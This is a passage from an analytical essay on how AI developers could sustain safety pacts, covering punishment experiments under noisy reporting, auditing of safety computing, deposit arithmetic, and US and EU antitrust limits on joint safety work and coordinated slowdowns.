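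When players saw one another's choices accurately, groups earned more as the available punishment became harsher, even after deducting the cost of punishing. With false reports, groups that could punish at ordinary strength earned significantly less than groups that could not punish at all, and this did not improve over time. Very harsh punishment increased cooperation, but it cost so much that groups earned about the same as those without punishment.

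Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt*, found that players were still very willing to punish when they had inaccurate information about who had contributed. More of the punishment then falls on people who did contribute, which gives them less reason to continue.

A 10% error rate is worse than it sounds for a group of five. If the errors are independent, there is a 41% chance each year that at least one honest developer looks like a cheat. Suppose the firms follow the grim trigger, so that one bad report ends all contributions for good. The weight *w* that each firm must put on the next year then rises from 0.375 to

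*w* ≥ 0.375 / 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.64

A firm with a weight of 0.9 would still contribute, but the pact would last less than two and a half years on average and deliver only about a fifth of the gain it would with accurate reports.

The developers could instead wait for two bad reports in a row about the same firm. This cuts the chance of a false accusation to 1% for each firm in any two-year period. But it lets a real cheat free-ride for two years, which by itself raises the required weight to about 0.61.

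The experiment's false reports made contributors look like free-riders. AI developers may face the opposite error, because free-riders can relabel other spending as safety spending and pass as contributors. Developers may therefore punish too little rather than punish the wrong firm, at least until a scandal makes them suspicious of everyone's figures.

Who decides on the punishment also matters. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) let groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. These groups cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished individually, mainly because voting reduced the punishment of people who had contributed. This held with both accurate and inaccurate information.

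*Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) found that giving one player all the power to punish ended the punishment of contributors but did not increase cooperation. Developers might do better to let an auditor establish the facts and then vote on the penalty themselves.

*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) examines another option, which is to punish the whole group when it misses a target. Suppose the five developers lend engineers to build a shared test suite. They can all see whether the suite is finished, but not which firm sent its weakest engineers. If every firm must pay a fine of more than 6 units when the group falls short, a firm that expects the others to contribute has no reason to cheat, even if nobody could identify it. However, one firm's honest mistake could also get all five fined.

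### What an auditor could certify

A bank record or a shared laboratory's usage log is enough to confirm a firm's contribution to safety work outside the firm. For work inside the firm, an auditor could read the records of which jobs ran on which chips and publish only whether safety got at least 5% of the firm's total computing. If the auditor published the total, rivals might learn how large a model the firm was training.

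The auditor could check a random sample of the records instead of reading them all. If a fifth of the jobs labelled as safety were product work, a random sample of 20 would include none of them only about 1% of the time. However, someone who understands the research would have to judge each job in the sample, and the firm might worry that this person would later work for a competitor.

An auditor could also confirm that a firm ran an agreed test on the same model it released, and could repeat the test to check the result. The auditor would find it much harder to certify that the firm's research was any good, or that the firm would not have done that research without the pact.

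Mistakes by the auditor make a deposit more expensive. The earlier figure of just over 12 units, for an auditor that catches half of all cheating, assumed that it never accuses an honest firm. If it wrongly accuses honest firms 10% of the time, the deposit *D* must satisfy

20 − 0.1*D* > 26 − 0.5*D*

so it must be more than 15 units. An honest firm would then expect to lose at least 1.5 units a year to false accusations. A right of appeal would help if it overturned more of the false accusations than the true ones.

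### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead, explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

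The table applies *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* to several things that developers might do.

| What the developers do | US antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports or design tests together | Low | Courts would probably weigh the benefits |
| Pause alone, without any understanding with rivals | Low | There is no agreement |
| All pause when a common auditor finds one firm's model dangerous | Uncertain | One firm's failed test holds back another firm's product |
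| Agree with one another to pause development | High | The agreement restricts output |
| Agree on a minimum price to pay for safety work | Very high | This is price fixing |
| Pause because a law requires it | None | The firms are obeying the law |

An agreement on safety spending could be lawful or raise antitrust problems, depending on what it covers. Paying for a defined joint project resembles ordinary joint research. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of training investment, release timing and the pace of innovation as riskier. A promise to give a shared laboratory a fixed number of computing hours therefore looks legally safer than a discussion of how each firm divides its whole computing budget.

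A conditional pledge such as "we will give if you give" protects a firm from being exploited in the contribution game, but in a race, "we will slow down if you slow down" is more likely to look like an offer to restrict output. A rival that publicly accepts the offer supplies evidence of an agreement. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training was legally safer because it didn't depend on what rivals did, but for the same reason it gave them no incentive to follow.

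Penalties can create legal problems too. Mondaq advises companies to consider whether a safety collaboration would exclude others. If the leading developers refused to share tests with a firm that had left their pact, that firm might claim they were trying to drive it out of the market.

Companies' public statements about slowing AI development can become evidence against them. In September 2026, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to such a slowdown. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI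 and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

These are only allegations, and the consumers would have to prove an agreement, not just similar behaviour. But even a weak case can be expensive to defend, and a successful one can lead to treble damages, which are three times the plaintiffs' loss. Cheap talk is free in the theory, but a company's lawyers may worry that it could lead to these legal costs.

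EU law similarly bans agreements that restrict competition, and it also covers "concerted practices", where firms coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU enforcers investigating pricing software say they need to show only concerted practices or an exchange of information. Developers that shared unreleased plans could therefore be at legal risk in the EU even if they had made no promises to one another.

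The EU is friendlier to joint research. A 2023 regulation says such cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. But the EU's competition chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*), so developers shouldn't expect much sympathy for a joint slowdown.

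### Exemptions and guidance

The United States already gives joint research some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss. However, the law doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) proposes extending the law's protection to pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and undergo outside review.

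Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance relating to the risks of frontier models. The draft would still let the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff in July 2026 would exempt AI developers that share information about threats. Such an exemption would help with incident reports, but probably not with an agreement on pace.

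The agencies could act faster by issuing guidance. Their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, published in 2000, described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. One zone covered partners with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither zone would much help a pact among all the leading developers.

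The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. They asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one after the comment period closed in May, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July.

Amodei's September call for a narrow waiver got a mixed reception. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said the government was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cyber threat information to cover AI, and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar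 reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that no developer had yet asked for a meeting.

However, Perfil also reports that OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This suggests that antitrust law does not prevent all safety talks, though it may make companies avoid the most useful subjects. Felstead suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exchange of tests to public models partly because they feared scrutiny.

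By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in mid-November, opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states how it would respond to a particular plan.

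A favourable letter would help a joint testing laboratory, and the developers could apply for one without waiting for Congress. The letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, although a court might find the agency's view persuasive. A pact to slow down would still be risky unless Congress protected it or required the slowdown.

### The risk of a safety cartel

An agreement to slow down could be profitable even if it made nobody safer. Suppose two developers each spend 30 units a year on new models, mainly to take customers from each other. If both stop for a year, each saves 30 units and keeps roughly the same customers, who go on paying for older models. The firms could describe this as caution, and they would have a financial incentive to exaggerate the danger.

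Courts may not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. One expert on the Chamber's panel cites a Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public. The expert argues that this decision may prevent agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety, and that agencies lack the expertise to make that tradeoff. Another panellist warns that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

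Safety standards can also favour large firms. A compulsory test that costs $20 million would take 0.1% of a developer's annual revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but 20% if it is $100 million. The newsletter aicentral says that a company that helps set the safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

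The worry about collusion is much stronger for a joint slowdown than for a joint fund. A fund costs its members money and produces tests that outsiders can inspect, so it would be a poor way to run a cartel. A slowdown can save its members money, and customers can't see the products they would otherwise have had. If Congress allowed a slowdown, it could set an expiry date, bar the developers from discussing prices or customers, and require an independent body to identify a specific danger first. It could also give smaller firms free access to the tests they would have to pass.
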